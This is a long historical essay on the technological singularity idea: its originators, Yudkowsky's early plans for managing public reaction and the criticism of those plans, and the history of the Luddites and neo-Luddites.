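# How the public, Luddites and religious critics have received the idea of a technological singularity

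## The singularity idea and how it reached the public

The technological singularity is the point at which smarter-than-human intelligence, or runaway technical progress, makes the human future unpredictable. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a place at which a curve goes to infinity and its equation stops giving useful values. A handful of mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea between the 1950s and the early 1990s, and enthusiasts on internet mailing lists then took it up as a cause. Most people outside that circle heard of it later and second-hand. Some resisted it and were called Luddites, after the English machine-breakers of 1811 to 1817. Religious critics objected to what believers in the singularity hoped for, other critics called the belief a religion, and pollsters eventually asked the public about it. Supporters and critics have often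 argued about different ideas, because the people who made the word famous did not all mean the same thing by it.

### The original statements

Stanislaw Ulam, a Polish-born mathematician, put the word "singularity" into print in an obituary of his friend John von Neumann, one of the founders of computer science. In one sentence of this long memoir, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation that centred on the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. Later writers often credit the phrase to von Neumann, but Ulam was paraphrasing, and the sentence does not mention thinking machines.

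Alan Turing argued in 1951 that machine thinking, once started, would not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers" (Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes with Turing in the Second World War, turned this into a step-by-step argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, including better designers. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. His conclusion also requires an unstated premise, that improving a machine does not get harder faster than the machine gets better at it.

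Good thought the first such machine would probably be built in the twentieth century and would spare people the need to invent anything else, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Writers who quote him tend to leave out that condition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, ends the quotation just before it in his history of the movement. The documentary maker James Barrat went through Good's papers and found that he had changed his mind. Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on building the machine early. Barrat writes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that, in a 1998 biographical note, Good suspected "survival" should read "extinction".

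Vernor Vinge, a mathematics professor in San Diego who also wrote science fiction, gave the idea its present name. He recalled first using the term on a panel in 1982, and in January 1983 he published a short piece in the magazine *Omni*, which the editors of the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry give as the earliest printed use they have found in the modern sense. His long statement came at a NASA-sponsored symposium ten years later. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that "the human era will be ended" shortly after. He added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He described four routes:

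- computers that "wake up" with superhuman intelligence;
- large computer networks that do so together with their users;
- links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human brain.

Vinge's forecast rested mostly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, on which three of the four routes depend. He wrote that if single neurons do far more computing than most researchers assumed, the hardware of 1992 might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion, and progress might level off in the early 2000s without a singularity. But he thought that if a singularity was possible it would happen, whatever governments decided, because the military and economic advantage of each advance was too great for any country to leave to its rivals.

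The American inventor Ray Kurzweil argued in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) that technology improves exponentially because each generation of tools helps to build the next. His *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) forecast human-level artificial intelligence by 2029 and gave the singularity its famous date, 2045. He chose 2045 because he projected that the machine intelligence built that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. Small errors in the assumed growth rate can move such dates by years. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) gives the doubling time of computing power as eighteen months to two years. From 2005 to 2045, a two-year doubling time multiplies computing power by about a million, and an eighteen-month one by about a hundred million. Reaching the larger figure at the slower rate would take another thirteen years.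 Kurzweil nonetheless repeated the 2029 and 2045 dates in 2024.

### Three claims under one word

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI theorist and one of the idea's most active early promoters, sorted these positions most clearly. In a 2007 essay for MIRI, the research institute he helped found, he separated three claims and gave each a modest and a strong form.

Kurzweil's claim is *accelerating change*. In its modest form, advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. In its strong form, progress follows smooth exponential curves, which a forecaster can use to estimate when a given technology will arrive.

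The idea of an *intelligence explosion* comes from I. J. Good. Its modest form holds that minds made smarter by technology will use their extra intelligence to make still smarter minds. The strong form adds that this process runs away, like a nuclear chain reaction, until it meets physical limits. According to Yudkowsky, this requires each improvement to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is one half, the chain adds up to two improvements, counting the first, and stops. If it is nine tenths, the total is ten. Above one, the chain continues until it reaches physical limits.

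Vinge's *event horizon* claim is that minds smarter than humans will make the future much stranger than most science fiction. In the strong version of the claim, nobody can predict that future at all, because knowing what a smarter mind would do requires being that smart.

Yudkowsky argued that the modest forms of these claims support each other but the strong forms conflict. Extending today's curves to describe 2099 means predicting what superhuman minds will do, which is impossible if the strong horizon claim is true. It also means assuming that the pace stays smooth after machines take over the research, which is wrong if the strong explosion claim is true. Kurzweil's curve also contains no singularity in the mathematical sense, because a quantity that doubles every two years is finite at every date. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI theory, worked out a case that does contain one.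 Suppose human-level machines need two years to double the speed of computers, and then run on the faster computers. The next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + … is four years, by which time the calculated speed is infinite. Real machines would hit a physical limit first, so the open question is how far away that limit is.

Objections to the singularity target different claims. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig observe that improvement in any one technology tends to follow an S-shaped curve, quick at first and then level. This counts against accelerating change, but it counts against an intelligence explosion only if machine intelligence levels off soon. Jeff Hawkins, who designed the Palm Pilot, challenged the strong form of the explosion claim, arguing that self-improving computers would just reach the limits of computing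 a bit sooner. A 2017 survey asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences about the explosion argument. Of those who answered, 29 per cent called it likely or quite likely to be broadly correct and 50 per cent called it unlikely or quite unlikely, though this was years before AI systems did much research. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* divides the self-improvement loop into software, chip design and chip production, and argues that the software loop will probably close first because training a new model takes far less time than building a factory.

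Damien Sullivan, posting to a mailing list as Twirlip of Greymist (1996), raised a good early objection to the horizon claim. He questioned the usual comparison with an ancient human lost in modern society. He granted that many adults from a few thousand years ago would be baffled, but argued that a child from that time, raised today, would presumably be no different from other children. Such incomprehension comes from upbringing and does not prove that there is a permanent barrier. The objection removes the most popular illustration of Vinge's deeper worry, but does not answer the worry itself, which concerns minds of a different kind.

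Public and religious objections also concern different claims about the singularity. The fear of losing a job depends only on the claim of accelerating change. People who want to halt dangerous research generally take the intelligence explosion seriously, sometimes more seriously than its admirers do. The gibe that the singularity is "the Rapture for nerds" applies best to the horizon claim, because people can attach any hope to a future about which nothing can be known. Many theological objections question whether anyone should welcome the outcome, without disputing the forecasts.

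### The first advocates

Transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death, turned the idea into a cause. Max More and Tom Morrow started *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and the Extropy Institute in 1992. They coined "extropy" as the opposite of entropy, a measure of disorder. According to Bostrom, the institute's email list mattered more than its conferences, and many people first encountered transhumanist views there in the mid-1990s. The early group had strong libertarian leanings. The Observer (1995) put the Extropians on its cover that March. Its reporter found programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers and libertarians crammed into an apartment in Culver City, California. Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, partly to shed the "cultishness" that critics saw in the earlier gatherings.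 It had about 3,000 members by the mid-2000s.

Transhumanists never agreed about the singularity, and some expected no sudden change from AI at all. The Extropians' glossary, in the version More (2001) posted to the list, mixes different claims, defining the singularity as a time when "our self-guided evolutionary development accelerates enormously" and beyond which nothing can reliably be conceived.

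The word "Singularitarian" began in the same circle. Mark Plus, an Extropian writer, coined it in 1991 for someone who believes that technological progress will bring a singularity. By his own account, quoted in the Alignment Forum entry on the term, Yudkowsky asked Plus for ownership of the word, and Plus agreed. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) redefined a Singularitarian as a person who thinks the creation of greater-than-human intelligence desirable "and who works to that end", so belief alone was no longer enough. He rated activism at 25 per cent for helping when a chance came along, 50 for looking for chances, and 80 for planning and creating them. He also excluded anyone who wanted a private singularity, such as a person hoping to become the first uploaded mind (a mind copied into a computer) and leave everyone else behind, because a Singularitarian had to be willing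 to share whatever fate befell most of humanity.

In July 2000, Yudkowsky and others created the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its early plans included publicity as well as research. Yudkowsky at first wanted to bring about, as quickly as possible, a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly outperforms the best humans in practically every field. Within about eight months he had begun to worry that a very intelligent machine would not automatically be kind, and the institute's purpose shifted from hastening superintelligence to making it safe.

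The strict definition of "Singularitarian" did not last. Kurzweil's 2005 book has a chapter titled "Ich bin ein Singularitarian", which applies the word to anyone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life. Others went back to using it for anyone who expects the event, and Yudkowsky suggested, perhaps as a joke, that the original activists call themselves "Elder Singularitarians", according to LessWrong's *Singularitarianism* entry. A critic who describes what Singularitarians believe may therefore mean a few dozen activists or several million readers.

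### From science fiction to ChatGPT

Science-fiction readers met the idea before the wider public did. Greg Bear's *Blood Music*, published as a story in 1983 and a novel in 1985, describes a runaway transformation set off by engineered cells. In Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), a few travellers find that the rest of humanity has vanished. Vinge thought writers felt the problem before anyone else because they had to invent the future in detail, and their best extrapolations kept running into "an opaque wall". The first mockery also came from science fiction. In 1994 a contributor to the magazine *Science Fiction Eye* described enthusiasm for the singularity as an illness whose sufferers dismiss microelectronics and genetic engineering as doomed industries. The joke comparing the singularity to the Rapture comes from a character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), according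 to SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* entry.

Magazines and popular books brought the idea to a wider public. *Whole Earth Review* printed a version of Vinge's paper in the winter of 1993, and *Wired* profiled the Extropians in October 1994. Damien Broderick, an Australian novelist and critic, published *The Spike*, an early popular book on the subject, in 1997. Kurzweil's 1999 book found a large readership and alarmed Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, among others. Joy responded in *Wired* in April 2000 with a call to give up certain lines of research. From then on, general readers encountered the singularity and the case against it at about the same time. A blogger at The New Atlantis, an American journal of technology and society, called Kurzweil's later book *The Singularity Is Near* "probably now the standard introductory text", though he also found it long and repetitive.

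In June 2008, *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the main professional body for electrical engineers, devoted a special issue to the singularity. It gave considerable space to doubters, including Hawkins and Gordon Moore, whose observation about the number of transistors on a chip underlies most of the forecasts. Moore thought the singularity would never happen. *Time* treated the idea more favorably in February 2011, putting "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal" on its cover and telling readers that it deserved sober evaluation.

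Films had been presenting related ideas for longer. CSER's *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future*, written at Cambridge University's centre for the study of existential risk, says that Good advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). *The Terminator* (1984) and *The Matrix* (1999) showed audiences machines that turn on their makers, and the characters in *Transcendence* (2014) talk about the singularity itself. People seem to have remembered the films better than the arguments. In April 2011 a *New Yorker* writer explained the singularity as "the 'Matrix' moment" when machines become as strong as people, or stronger, which is none of the three claims. Slate's *Singularity, transhumanism, humanity+* (2014) reported that the word brought up far more Google results than "transhumanism", yet few people were willing to call themselves Singularitarians. The count overstates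 interest in the idea, since mathematicians and physicists use the word too, but the reluctance fits the rest of the history, in which many people had heard of the idea and very few wanted to join a movement.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the public could for the first time form a view by using a machine instead of reading a forecast. More than a billion people now use AI systems, and by late 2026 some of the people who build them say the singularity has begun. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", and Elon Musk made the same claim that month. Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, dated its start to 1 January 2026. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that it had begun that year, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has placed humanity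 in its "foothills". They do not all mean what Vinge meant. Altman describes "one crazy exponential" with no single tipping point, which is accelerating change without Vinge's horizon. Vinge, who died in 2024, had expected the idea to loom larger over human affairs until it became commonplace, and the latest date he gave for the singularity, 2030, is still four years off.

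## How early advocates expected the public to react

The most detailed record of how an early advocate expected outsiders to react to the singularity is *The Plan to Singularity*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote at about the age of twenty. He mentioned starting it in a mailing-list post of June 1999 and announced the finished text on 1 January 2000, with 2010 as the target date. Most of the plan concerns software, staff and money, but Yudkowsky (2000) also set out who would probably object, why, and how advocates should write to provoke as few objectors as possible. He called this work "memetics", from "meme", an idea that spreads from mind to mind. These are one man's expectations, and he admitted that his advice on the timing of publicity came down to "wing it".

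He gave even odds that nanotechnology, machines that build things molecule by molecule, would arrive by about 2010. He expected a war fought with it to follow, with a real chance of killing everyone. He thought the best protection was a machine smarter than any human, which had to be built before nanotechnology arrived. He therefore saw anything that slowed this work, including public alarm, as a danger to humanity.

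### Whom he expected to object

Yudkowsky wrote that no group yet opposed the project directly and that advocates should try to keep it that way, but he did not expect this to last. He thought a "substantial fraction of the population" would probably react badly. For some people, the singularity would contradict deeply held moral principles. Others had learned how to react from *Star Trek*, whose villains include the Borg, half-machine beings that absorb other species into a single mind.

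He sorted audiences by what he wanted from them. He wanted Internet tycoons and programmers to hear the whole case and join the cause, and science-fiction fans and readers of *Wired* to come to feel that the singularity belonged to them. He merely worried about the reactions of other groups, which in America alone included company chiefs, Greenpeace, politicians, television reporters, teenagers, televangelists, "honest religious fundamentalists", the middle class, the urban poor, and truck drivers who had lost their jobs.

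Yudkowsky's two reasons, moral principle and the influence of television, do not account for every opponent. A truck driver who has lost a job to a machine could object without either. Yudkowsky did address jobs elsewhere in the plan. He thought that Luddites always turn out to be wrong, because new jobs replace the old ones, but he conceded that people can only retrain so fast. He therefore wanted advocates to speed up uses of AI that would steady the economy, such as teaching, and to hold back those that would raise productivity so quickly that they caused mass unemployment. He proposed only persuasion to answer moral objections.

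The easiest route, as he described it, needed rich supporters in Silicon Valley, politicians who did not interfere, no television fad about the singularity, and "citadels of technophobia worrying about something else". (Advocates used "technophobia" to mean fear or dislike of technology as such.) He doubted that this was possible, because it required that almost nobody outside a technology-loving minority hear of the idea, believe it or pass it on, and he thought somebody else would spread it if the advocates did not. He thought an American ban on AI research unlikely unless the singularity became a major public issue, and expected milder measures such as cuts in government funding and rules on disclosure. He also considered, in general terms, how the project might get around any regulation.

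### Shock levels

To decide how much to tell each audience, Yudkowsky used a scale that he had published in 1999. A person's shock level is the most advanced technology that he or she can contemplate calmly, which may be well short of the most advanced one that he or she has heard of. The scale has five steps:

- Level 0: the technology of everyday life. Yudkowsky put most people here, including most journalists and politicians.
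- Level 1: the near frontier, such as virtual reality or living to a hundred. These are the early adopters.
- Level 2: medical immortality, travel between planets and major genetic engineering. The typical science-fiction fan is here.
- Level 3: nanotechnology, human-level AI and the copying of minds into computers. This was the transhumanists' own level.
- Level 4: the singularity itself, with minds so far beyond the human that Yudkowsky, borrowing from Vinge's fiction, called them "Powers".

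Yudkowsky's working rule was to avoid, where possible, taking anyone up more than two levels. Shock strengthens both good and bad reactions, so a writer needs enough to make readers curious but no more. A science-fiction fan at level 2 can therefore hear about Powers, and an early adopter at level 1 can hear about nanotechnology and human-level AI. The rule fails for the general public, who are at level 0. Yudkowsky thought that little could be said about the singularity below level 3, and he accepted that advocates might have to break the rule for these readers.

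Yudkowsky's scale caught on in his own circle. The Foresight Institute, in *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels*, told its readers, who were mostly interested in nanotechnology, that this scale or one like it was "a key tool of memetic engineering", and that careful wording could move people up it. In October 2000, Yudkowsky complained that nearly everyone misused shock levels to describe what fascinated a person, when he had meant what no longer startled them. He joked that New Age believers were really at about minus three, because pyramids still impressed them.

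*Shock Levels are Point Estimates*, a post on the website LessWrong, raised a more serious objection. A poorly informed forecaster might give molecular manufacturing, faster-than-light travel, psychic powers and perpetual motion each a 20 per cent chance of arriving within a century. A well-informed one might give them 70, 8, 1 and 1 per cent. Both sets of figures add up to 80, so on average both forecasters expect the same amount of upheaval. But if each has to give a single picture of the future, the first rounds every figure down to nothing and describes a world like today's, which looks like level 0. The second describes a world with molecular manufacturing, which looks like level 3. If this is right, an advocate facing a sceptical audience might do better to ask it to weigh several possible futures than to lead it level by level towards one.

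### Three kinds of document

Yudkowsky estimated that at least 1,000 people had to actually read a piece to produce one useful recruit. This was an order-of-magnitude estimate based on his experience with one of his own websites. He thought readers already at level 2 or 3 might be ten times as likely to become recruits. On those figures, fifty recruits would take 50,000 ordinary readers or 5,000 at those levels, so he wanted to begin with the technology site Slashdot and science-fiction magazines, move on to *Wired* and a "Silicon Crusade", and approach the general public last, if at all.

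He then wrote that some readers who come across an article on the singularity give up, some finish it and go no further, and a few look for more on the web. He matched three kinds of writing to these stages. A first-step document is the first thing a stranger sees on the subject, such as a magazine article, a television interview or a simple web page. Second-step documents are the pages it points to, which only curious or horrified readers will open. Everything else is a third-step document, written for people who already follow the subject. He put his own *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) in this last group, and he opened it by apologizing that he had written it for readers familiar enough with the issues to have taken a position on them.

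Yudkowsky called his rule for simplified texts "invariance under the whole story". A writer may leave things out, but the reasoning and emotions that remain must still hold once the reader learns the rest. The rule led to two tests. Someone who reads on must not feel that the first article was a lie, and the writer must not state anything he disbelieves or appeal to a feeling he would not act on himself. As an example that fails both tests, Yudkowsky imagined telling newcomers that a few people with enhanced intelligence would stay on the human scale and help with scientific discoveries. He actually expected Powers that could rebuild the solar system molecule by molecule, and readers who found that out would know they had been misled. He thought it better to say that smarter minds would help, leave the form of the help vague, and let readers imagine as much as they could bear.

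### An article for a general audience

Under Yudkowsky's rules, a one-page article by an advocate in a Sunday newspaper in 2000, aimed at readers at level 1, would discuss nanotechnology and AI and explain that nobody can know in detail what a mind smarter than ours would do. It would present the singularity as a task undertaken for everyone's good, an approach he thought most writers on future technology neglected. It would also appeal to at least one emotion, perhaps the wish to see old problems solved, and end with a short web address, because people seldom type long ones.

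Yudkowsky wanted the newspaper article to leave out the Powers and the intelligence explosion, on which his own plans depended. Readers would get only Vinge's horizon and some accelerating change. He allowed writers pressed for space one shortcut, asking what happens to the doubling of computer speed once AIs do the research. That question summarizes the explosion argument, so the line between what to tell and what to hold back was not very firm. The article would also leave out the Singularitarian mailing list and even the existence of a group of Singularitarians, which he reserved for later documents.

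Before sending off a piece of writing, an advocate would reread each sentence as if a hostile reporter had quoted it alone. Readers repeat the highlights of an argument in any order, so the highlights must not cause panic on their own. Yudkowsky said he had learned this from a bad experience with a friendly writer.

### Answering "unnatural equals immoral"

Yudkowsky most wanted to overcome the belief that whatever is unnatural is wrong. He advised against attacking superstition, because people do not give up their morality when a stranger tells them to, though he thought it safe to criticise bad television, which everyone agrees is bad. He also advised against promising eternal life or boundless wealth, because people who distrust the unnatural have already learned to distrust those too. Instead, advocates had to offer a moral reason that the audience would recognise as higher than its own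 objection, such as healing the world or having the courage to face the unknown (he also spoke of "holiness"). He thought that people in rich countries badly lacked the belief that they could change anything, and that advocates who gave it to them should beat technophobia "hands-down".

Yudkowsky later wrote something close to what he had recommended. In a summary on his website of the essay *Transhumanism as Simplified Humanism*, he asks why the rule that life is good and death is bad should reverse at some critical age. The plan had told advocates not to use long life as bait, and here he presents it instead as a moral rule that the reader already accepts. This is a stronger argument than a promise, though it does not address people who think a natural span is part of what makes a life good.

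### Is staged disclosure honest?

Yudkowsky knew that a strict journalist would call partial presentation a form of lying. He argued that the web had changed what a document is. Since a printed article can include a web address that leads readers to everything else, he thought the whole set of linked pages should be judged together. He saw no point in toning down the advanced pages, since hostile readers would accuse the advocates of plotting humanity's end whatever they wrote. He also published his strategy. He thought it fair to let readers warm to the hopes before they met the risks, but unethical to use that warmth to persuade them that there were no risks.

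This defence is reasonable for a textbook but works less well here. A physics teacher leaves out relativity because beginners cannot follow it, whereas Yudkowsky left out the Powers because beginners might object to them. He also estimated that hardly any readers would become recruits. Those who read no further than the newspaper article would keep a picture that its author had left vague so that they would imagine something milder than he expected.

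His rule also assumes that a few benevolent enhanced humans and Powers that rebuild the solar system differ only in scale, with the same benefits, risks and moral questions. Many people would disagree, and might welcome the first but want a say before anyone attempted the second. Yudkowsky did not plan to give them one, and wrote that if the advocates could get all the way to the singularity without its becoming a matter of public policy, "I think maybe we should". He thought the decisive machine's engineers should decide how to design it, and he did not think that even a worldwide vote would improve their decision.

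An earlier post suggests how vague Yudkowsky was willing to be. *The next 100 months*, from October 1999, imagines a scheme, run by Singularitarians, in which people everywhere lend their spare computing power to charity one day a month. In the scenario, his institute asks for a turn in July 2007 with a press release full of technical jargon, and nobody says "Singularity". The tone is playful, but a donor who later learned the whole story would feel deceived, so the scenario fails the test he published eleven weeks later. By then he had dropped the idea of running the AI across the internet, mainly because it would invite protest and regulation.

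### How the forecast held up

Yudkowsky's statement that nobody opposed the project was out of date within about three months. The first widely read attack, by Bill Joy, came from Silicon Valley and appeared in *Wired*, both of which Yudkowsky had considered friendly. Joy also did not fit the scale, which runs from shock to calm acceptance. He could discuss level 3 technologies in detail and they frightened him, but the scale has no place for someone who understands an idea thoroughly and opposes it.

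Yudkowsky was right that others would spread the idea if his circle did not. Kurzweil spread it, and *Time* then put immortality on its cover, the kind of bait that the plan warned against. Yudkowsky was partly right about screen fiction, since a *New Yorker* writer could explain the singularity by pointing to *The Matrix*. But not all broadcasters behaved as he feared. According to the LessWrong post *Glenn Beck discusses the Singularity, cites SI researchers*, the American conservative presenter Glenn Beck ended his book *Cowards* with a chapter called "The Coming Intelligence Explosion", which drew on the work of Yudkowsky's institute. Beck opened with a time traveller showing an iPhone to scientists in 1678, an easy first step for a reader at level 0, but his chapter title named the claim that Yudkowsky would have kept from such readers.

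The separation between kinds of document did not hold. *Yudkowsky and MIRI*, a 2017 blog post, describes a machine-learning researcher who had a very low opinion of Yudkowsky and everything connected with him. As evidence, the researcher produced an old page for would-be AI programmers, which the researcher thought was clearly the work of a crank and the blogger at first took for a parody. This was only one researcher, but the failure is predictable, because a search engine takes a stranger straight to the third step.

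The plan left out some causes of the hostility. *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, another LessWrong post, points out that people who hear someone claim to be working on the fate of the world may take it as a bid for attention and status. The advocates' choice of language could cause this reaction even without television. David Wood, a later advocate, writes in Mindplex's *Against Contractionism* that the singularity has acquired a "shadow" of associated beliefs and attitudes that depart from its core ideas, and that hostile readers use this shadow to dismiss the whole idea.

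The campaign to win over the public never took the form Yudkowsky had sketched. By 2013, in Open Philanthropy's record of a conversation about MIRI strategy, he and his colleagues described their work as gathering people who could solve technical problems, with outreach limited to small pilot projects. Supporters kept writing introductions. One reading list, *Engaging First Introductions to AI Risk*, gives newcomers essays and stories before more technical pieces, much like the old three steps but without the secrecy about the group.

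### Five academics respond

At about the same time, Nick Bostrom tried the opposite approach, arguing openly that machines had a substantial probability of outsmarting humans within fifty years, that the consequences would be immense, and that people should therefore take the prospect seriously. He wrote the paper in 1999 and published it in *Futures* in 2003. The journal printed five commentaries, which Bostrom quoted and answered in *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*. Hardly any of the objections were of the kinds Yudkowsky had forecast.

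Ellen Jenkins agreed that the subject deserved attention but doubted the forecast. She thought that Bostrom had confused progress on AI's modest goals with progress towards its grand ones, and had reduced human experience to signal processing. Bostrom replied that people with severe sensory and motor disabilities develop normal minds on far less input than a computer can receive. Jenkins also disliked the word "outsmart" in his title because it suggested machines plotting against people, and he conceded the point. Jerry Ravetz thought that anyone familiar with the failures of large computer systems would soon give up the fantasy of ever-smarter machines. Bostrom answered that this objection applied mainly to hand-written programs, and that systems modelled on the brain could tolerate faults. He has proved right on this, since today's leading AI systems are trained neural networks.

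Steve Fuller accepted Bostrom's forecast but doubted that it mattered. He argued that history depends on knowledge available to a critical mass of reasonably well-off people, and that Bostrom had given no reason to think ordinary middle-class people would have the machines he predicted. Bostrom replied that software costs almost nothing to copy. So many ordinary people now use AI that today's systems meet Fuller's condition, though not in the way either of them described. Graham Molitor accepted the main argument.

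Only Rakesh Kapoor made a moral objection. He called AI "value-less and soul-less", which sounds like the reaction Yudkowsky had expected, but his questions were about who would benefit. He asked whether AI would help the 1.2 billion people living on less than a dollar a day, or do anything about war and climate change. Bostrom answered that a technology should not have to solve every problem before people may welcome it, and that even slight help with one would be worth a great deal. He added that superintelligence had about as good a chance as any technology of solving them all at once. A reader who shared Kapoor's worries might well have taken that as another large promise. Bostrom did not accept Ravetz's call to start drawing "the lines of struggle", and asked people to keep open minds while they still understood so little.

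### What the author made of it later

Yudkowsky attached a note to the plan saying that much of it had become obsolete since the Singularity Institute began in July 2000. He had come to think that a small private team might build the first self-improving AI, so there was no need to create an industry or work in the open. The note lists these changes and the sections on setting up an institute, but not the advice on public opinion, and it keeps the old strategy as a fallback. He has since disowned everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier, telling readers to assume that a different person with the same name wrote it. His *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002) now carries a notice that later essays have replaced it.

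A critic who had read through the old mailing lists argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that Yudkowsky's early forecasts show a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. The critic also argued that Yudkowsky's present near-certainty of disaster from AI, which has led him to call for a halt, looks much like his former fear of nanotechnology. The critic admitted to having picked the examples selectively, and one defender replied that a mixed record is to be expected from someone who starts early in a new field. The dispute is mostly about how far to trust Yudkowsky on AI, but the nanotechnology forecast is also relevant to how he proposed to treat the public. His case for reaching the singularity before most people had a chance to argue about it depended on a deadline of about 2010, and that year passed without nanotechnological weapons or a smarter-than-human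 machine.

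## What "Luddite" means and whom it fits

Advocates of the singularity often called their expected opponents "Luddites", a word with three meanings. Historians use it for the English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1817 in disputes over wages and control of their work. Since 1990, a small number of writers and activists have called themselves neo-Luddites because they reject much of modern technology on principle. In everyday speech, a Luddite is anyone who objects to a new device or cannot work it. In the Smithsonian magazine article *What the Luddites Really Fought Against*, Richard Conniff quotes a British woman who was locked out of her house and called her husband a "stupid Luddite" because his phone was off.

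### The machine-breakers of 1811 to 1817

The stocking frame, a knitting machine the Luddites often attacked, was already more than two hundred years old, and many Luddites were skilled machine operators. They objected to how employers were using the machines. Binfield (2004), who edited the Luddites' letters and songs, describes two grievances among the knitters of Nottinghamshire. Employers used extra-wide frames to make cheap material, which they cut up and sewed into shoddy stockings instead of knitting each stocking in one piece. They also hired "colts", workers who had not served the seven-year apprenticeship the law required.

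On 11 March 1811, after a peaceful gathering in Nottingham, knitters smashed frames in the nearby village of Arnold. They claimed to follow a commander named Ned Ludd, who did not exist. Within a year the attacks had spread to the cotton districts around Manchester, where steam looms were pushing down weavers' pay, and to Yorkshire. There the croppers, who trimmed woollen cloth with hand shears weighing forty or fifty pounds, were losing work to mechanical shearing frames.

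These workers had few lawful ways to bargain. An act of 1799 had forbidden trade unions, as Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking* explains, and the knitters' public negotiations with their employers in December 1811 got them nothing. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". The government sent thousands of soldiers in response and made machine-breaking punishable by death. According to The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*, the authorities hanged 17 men after a special court sat at York in January 1813.

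Binfield argues that machinery was not the main cause of the Luddite movement, because the attacks stopped even though the frames and looms stayed. They stopped after the government lifted its restrictions on trade with Napoleonic Europe, food became cheaper, and employers made some concessions on wages and the use of machines. This is suggestive, but the government was also sending spies and troops into the same districts, so the men may have stopped out of fear, with their grievances unchanged.

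Some historians think more than money was at stake. A writer in *American Scientist* contrasts the economic reading with that of Kirkpatrick Sale, an American author who thinks the Luddites were defending a way of life and hated the machine itself. The Luddites' threatening letters support both views, since some Luddites would have accepted the machines for better pay and others wanted them gone. One letter, quoted by the historian Randall in *Engines of Mischief*, threatens to burn buildings that contain shearing frames unless the owner pays the people who work them better. Another, quoted by Sale, gives a manufacturer near Manchester seven days to remove his machines or lose his factory.

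Roszak's essay *In Defense of the Living Earth* is sympathetic to modern critics of technology, but he suspects they would find the original Luddites disappointingly moderate. He thinks the men of 1811 would have settled for a living wage and some job security.

### The neo-Luddites

For about 180 years, "Luddite" was a fairly rare word for someone with an irrational and violent fear of machines, according to Books & Culture, an American Christian review. Chellis Glendinning, a psychologist in New Mexico, tried to change that with *Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto* (1990). She had just written a book about people who had been made ill by technology, through asbestos, pesticides, radiation or faulty contraceptives, and she saw them as the Luddites' successors.

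Glendinning's first principle is that neo-Luddites are not against technology as such. They oppose technologies that destroy lives and communities, and any that come from a worldview that treats rationality, possessions and technical development as the keys to human happiness. Her second principle is that all technologies are political. She argues that a machine built by a mass society for profit or war will serve that society whoever uses it, however good their intentions. Her third is that people should not judge a technology by what it does for them personally. Someone who says "I couldn't live without my word processor" leaves out the workers poisoned in electronics plants and the power that databases give to corporations.

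She then proposed to dismantle nuclear, chemical, genetic engineering, television, electromagnetic and computer technologies. In their place she wanted solar, wind and water power, organic farming and other tools small enough for their users to understand and control. This programme is much broader than anything the Nottingham knitters asked for, and it is hard to reconcile with her first principle, since little of the modern economy would survive it. Her third principle also excludes the everyday Luddite, because a complaint about a new phone is the kind of personal reaction she thought too narrow.

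Sale turned these ideas into a history and a political argument. In January 1995 he took a sledgehammer to a computer on stage, which Utne Reader's *The Luddites are Back* compares with the original frame-breaking. That year he published *Rebels Against the Future*, a book on the Luddites, and drew seven lessons from it in an article for *The Nation*, which is preserved in Elon University's collection of predictions. He argues, roughly, that technologies are never neutral, and that industrialism brings continual upheaval because it values speed, novelty and growth. In his view, the state depends on industry and will always defend it, so revolt is futile and reform achieves little. He still considers resistance a moral duty, and thinks its political task is to make people ask of each machine what problem it solves, who loses by it, and whether it concentrates power or spreads it.

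Sale described what resistance remains if revolt and reform are both hopeless in a 1996 speech to the Second Luddite Congress, which a magazine printed under the misspelt title *The Lubbites*. He wanted peaceful persuasion, slow if necessary, to change what people believe. He drew this lesson from the Luddites' murder of a Yorkshire mill owner in 1812, after which, in his account, neighbours stopped protecting the machine-breakers. But he also told his audience to "name the enemy, which is technology", and compared it with Satan and Moloch. That goes beyond Glendinning's first principle, although Sale still hoped for technologies in harmony with nature.

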